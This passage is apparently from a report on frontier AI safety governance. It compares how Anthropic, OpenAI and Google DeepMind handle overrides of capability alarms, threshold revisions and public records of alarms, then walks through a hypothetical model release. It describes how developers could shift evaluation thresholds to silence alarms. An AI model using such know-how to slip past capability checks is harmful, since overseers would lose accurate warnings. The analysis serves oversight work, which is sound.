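A panel clears an alarm when it concludes that the alarm is false. An override lets the developer proceed without the prescribed response even though the alarm may be true. The two are easy to confuse, and a developer has a reason to describe an override as a clearance, since that sounds much better than admitting it proceeded despite the alarm.

Five rules would make overrides easier to check. Somebody should write down the reasons for the override, whoever decides should have no stake in the release, the override should expire, interim safeguards should stay on until it does, and the developer should publish the decision. The next table compares these rules with the three companies' frameworks.

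| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A report must explain why the benefits justify the risks | The Safety Advisory Group receives reports on capabilities and safeguards | A formal decision on whether to accept the risk |
| Decider without a stake | The chief executive and a safety officer decide; two oversight bodies must approve some decisions | Leadership decides; a board committee can reverse it | Not specified |
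| Expiry date | None, but regular reports revisit the risks | None described | None described |
| Interim safeguards | Keep those already described, or report the change | Halt development at the highest threshold if safeguards are inadequate | Apply some before a model reaches a threshold |
| Publication | Yes, with redactions disclosed | Reasons for major releases | Publishes reports, without a firm commitment to do so |

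Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026. The description of OpenAI's rules comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company decides whether to accept a risk in the last of five steps, after assessing the risk with safeguards in place. The entry on publication is based on the earlier version of that framework, which Stelling and colleagues scored.

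Stelling and colleagues found the most room for improvement in governance. The median company scored 20%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 75%. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good habits but a vague document would score badly.

None of the three gives the decision to someone without a stake. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must approve a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Requiring approval here is sensible because competition makes that argument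 especially tempting. At OpenAI, leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision. Either company could also require its oversight body to approve every override before release. Board members would still have a conflict of interest, though a smaller one than the chief executive's, because they have duties to the company.

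The largest gap is the lack of expiry dates for overrides. A developer could let an override last 90 days, after which the prescribed safeguards would take effect automatically. Renewal would require new evidence and a different person's signature. Without those conditions, renewing an override might become a habit, as when plant operators shelve the same alarm every shift.

Outsiders can check an override only if they see the evidence and can publish what they think of it. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, gives the Trust a veto over who reviews, and asks for public comments within 30 days. But it requires an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic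 declared this threshold met on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share offering, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Read literally, the policy therefore requires outside review of the released models only if the Trust requests it, because none of them has crossed the threshold.

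Anthropic has invited reviews on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. METR was free to disclose these redactions. Readers can therefore learn the reviewers' conclusion but can't retrace most of their reasoning.

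### When a threshold changes after it fires

A developer that changes a threshold after an alarm may be correcting a mistake or avoiding an unwelcome result. Google DeepMind revised its weapons threshold soon after Deep Think set off an alarm, and outsiders could not tell which it was doing. Criteria written in advance, a rescoring of older models, and outside review would help them tell the difference.

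In the next table, a hypothetical developer has an alert threshold of 50. It has resolved the alarms for models A, B and C, and model D has just set off a new one.

| Model | Score | What the developer later found | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | Capability absent | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| B | 57 | Capability absent | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
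| C | 66 | Capability present | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| D | 63 | Not yet known | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

Raising the threshold to 60 would have prevented two false alarms without missing the dangerous model. Raising it to 70 would silence the new alarm, but the rescoring shows it would also have missed model C.

However, a threshold of 64 would also pass this check, and it would clear model D. With so few models, a developer can nearly always find a threshold that fits the past results and gives the answer it wants. The developer therefore needs to write down beforehand what evidence would justify a change, for example that two different harder tests have cleared every model scoring below the proposed threshold. It should also judge the model that set off the alarm by the old threshold and apply the new one only to later models.

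For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is currently met if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again on 8 July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic's published reason is that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate.

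The timing invites suspicion because the company had said in February that it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed its models as of 15 July, a week after the revision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unpublished version that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

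Even so, the change looks more like a correction than an attempt to avoid trouble. Anthropic published its reason and a marked-up copy of the changes, and the revised threshold was still crossed four months later. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security could keep pace with development. A company that had changed the threshold to avoid trouble would hardly have announced a pause. Anthropic could have removed most of the remaining doubt by publishing the July assessment under both definitions.

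Other companies have left less to check. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments between versions of their frameworks without a clear justification. In its February 2025 framework, for example, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it might give outside testers fuller copies of some publications. METR (2026) set a better example when it revised its review of an earlier Anthropic report, publishing the original and the update together with an appendix on the differences.

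A threshold shared by several companies would be harder for any one of them to move. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit, while letting companies set stricter ones. They worked out an illustrative threshold for cyberattack, but concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number for biological weapons, one of the dangers where a common threshold would matter most.

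### What a performance record can show

If a developer kept a public record of its alarms, outsiders could use it to judge the next one. The record should give the number of alarms raised, confirmed, cleared, overridden and still open, and the time taken to resolve each. It should also list misses and the date each was discovered.

Anthropic already keeps a record like this for its safety plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives each former goal's original wording, target date and outcome. One goal was to develop an internal method that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of January 2027, and recorded it as complete in October. The company has also published its own lapses, such as a round of evaluations in 2024 that finished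 three days late. Keeping similar records for alarms is a proposal that would extend this practice only slightly.

Misses are the hardest entries to fill in because nobody is looking for them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters. This shows how long a failure can go unnoticed even at a company that checks, though in this case it was a failed safeguard rather than a missed capability.

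A handful of alarms a year gives only a very weak estimate of precision, the share of alarms that are true. If one of a year's five alarms is true, the measured precision is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 72%. After four such years, with four true alarms out of 20, the interval still runs from 6% to 44%. Narrowing it to about ten percentage points either side would take around 60 alarms, or 12 years, and the tests and models would have changed many times by then.

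The miss rate is even harder to estimate. If three models have had a dangerous capability and the indicators caught all three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

Pooling records from several developers would help only if they counted the same things. Anterola and colleagues point out that a cyber capability could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, so the same result could be recorded as a true alarm at one company and a false alarm at the other.

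A developer could also plant test cases, for example by training older models in a harmless skill that resembles a dangerous one, mixing their results with real ones, and checking whether the indicators and the panel detect them. If they caught all of 20 planted cases, the miss rate for cases of that kind would probably be below 14%. But each planted case adds an alarm that turns out not to matter, so too many could cause the fatigue they were meant to detect. Staff should know that such cases exist but not when to expect one. The driller at Pryor Trust knew when to expect most of the rig's drills because he ran them himself.

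### One release, from first flags to final decision

Suppose the developer in the main example tests a new model on its 24 indicators, and three raise flags. If the indicators were independent, about 12% of safe models would set off three or more, so the count alone is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The owner of each flagged indicator opens its record and starts the required action. The next table shows how the panel's estimates change.

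| Flag | Chance of the capability before testing | After the flag | After a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion study | 0.5% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| Biology quiz | 10% | 67% | 31% |
| Simulated cyberattacks | 25% | 71% | 53% |

The persuasion study has 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. With an 8% chance that the alarm is real, the cheapest sensible response is to monitor how staff use the model and repeat the study with twice as many people. The second study finds no effect, and the panel clears the alarm in the third week.

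The biology quiz has the same error rates, but repeating it would not address the worry that it measures textbook knowledge. The panel instead asks experts to test the model on practical laboratory problems, with 80% power and a 10% false-alarm rate. The model does not reach the alert threshold, but a 31% chance that it could help with a weapon is still far too high to rule out the danger. The filters from the previous model stay on, so this alarm does not delay the release. A laboratory trial with novices begins, and the record lists the alarm as open.

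The main disagreement is over the cyberattack test. The model solved 8 of 20 attacks, one above the alert threshold, and then 12 of the 40 reserve attacks. It would have solved about 8 of those 40 if its true success rate were 20%, and about 18 if it were 45%. The result falls between the two, so the chance that the higher rate is the true one is near one half. At that probability, the preferred response in the earlier table is to limit the model's cyber functions to vetted users.

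In the fifth week, an engineer suggests raising the alert threshold to 9, which would have kept the test from flagging this model. The criteria set in advance don't allow a change because of one unresolved alarm, so the panel defers the suggestion to the next scheduled review.

The head of sales then asks for an override, because a competitor has released a similar model to everyone. The request has to include the total of cost and expected harm, which would be about 28 units with monitoring alone and 16 if access stays limited. A board committee whose members' pay does not depend on the release refuses to open the cyber functions to the public. It does let 40 existing corporate customers use them for 60 days, with full logging, before their vetting is complete.

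The developer releases the model in the eighth week with the biology filters on and the cyber functions limited. The published report includes all three flags, both rounds of results, and the committee's reasons for allowing the exception. On day 60, nine of the 40 customers have not passed vetting and automatically lose access.
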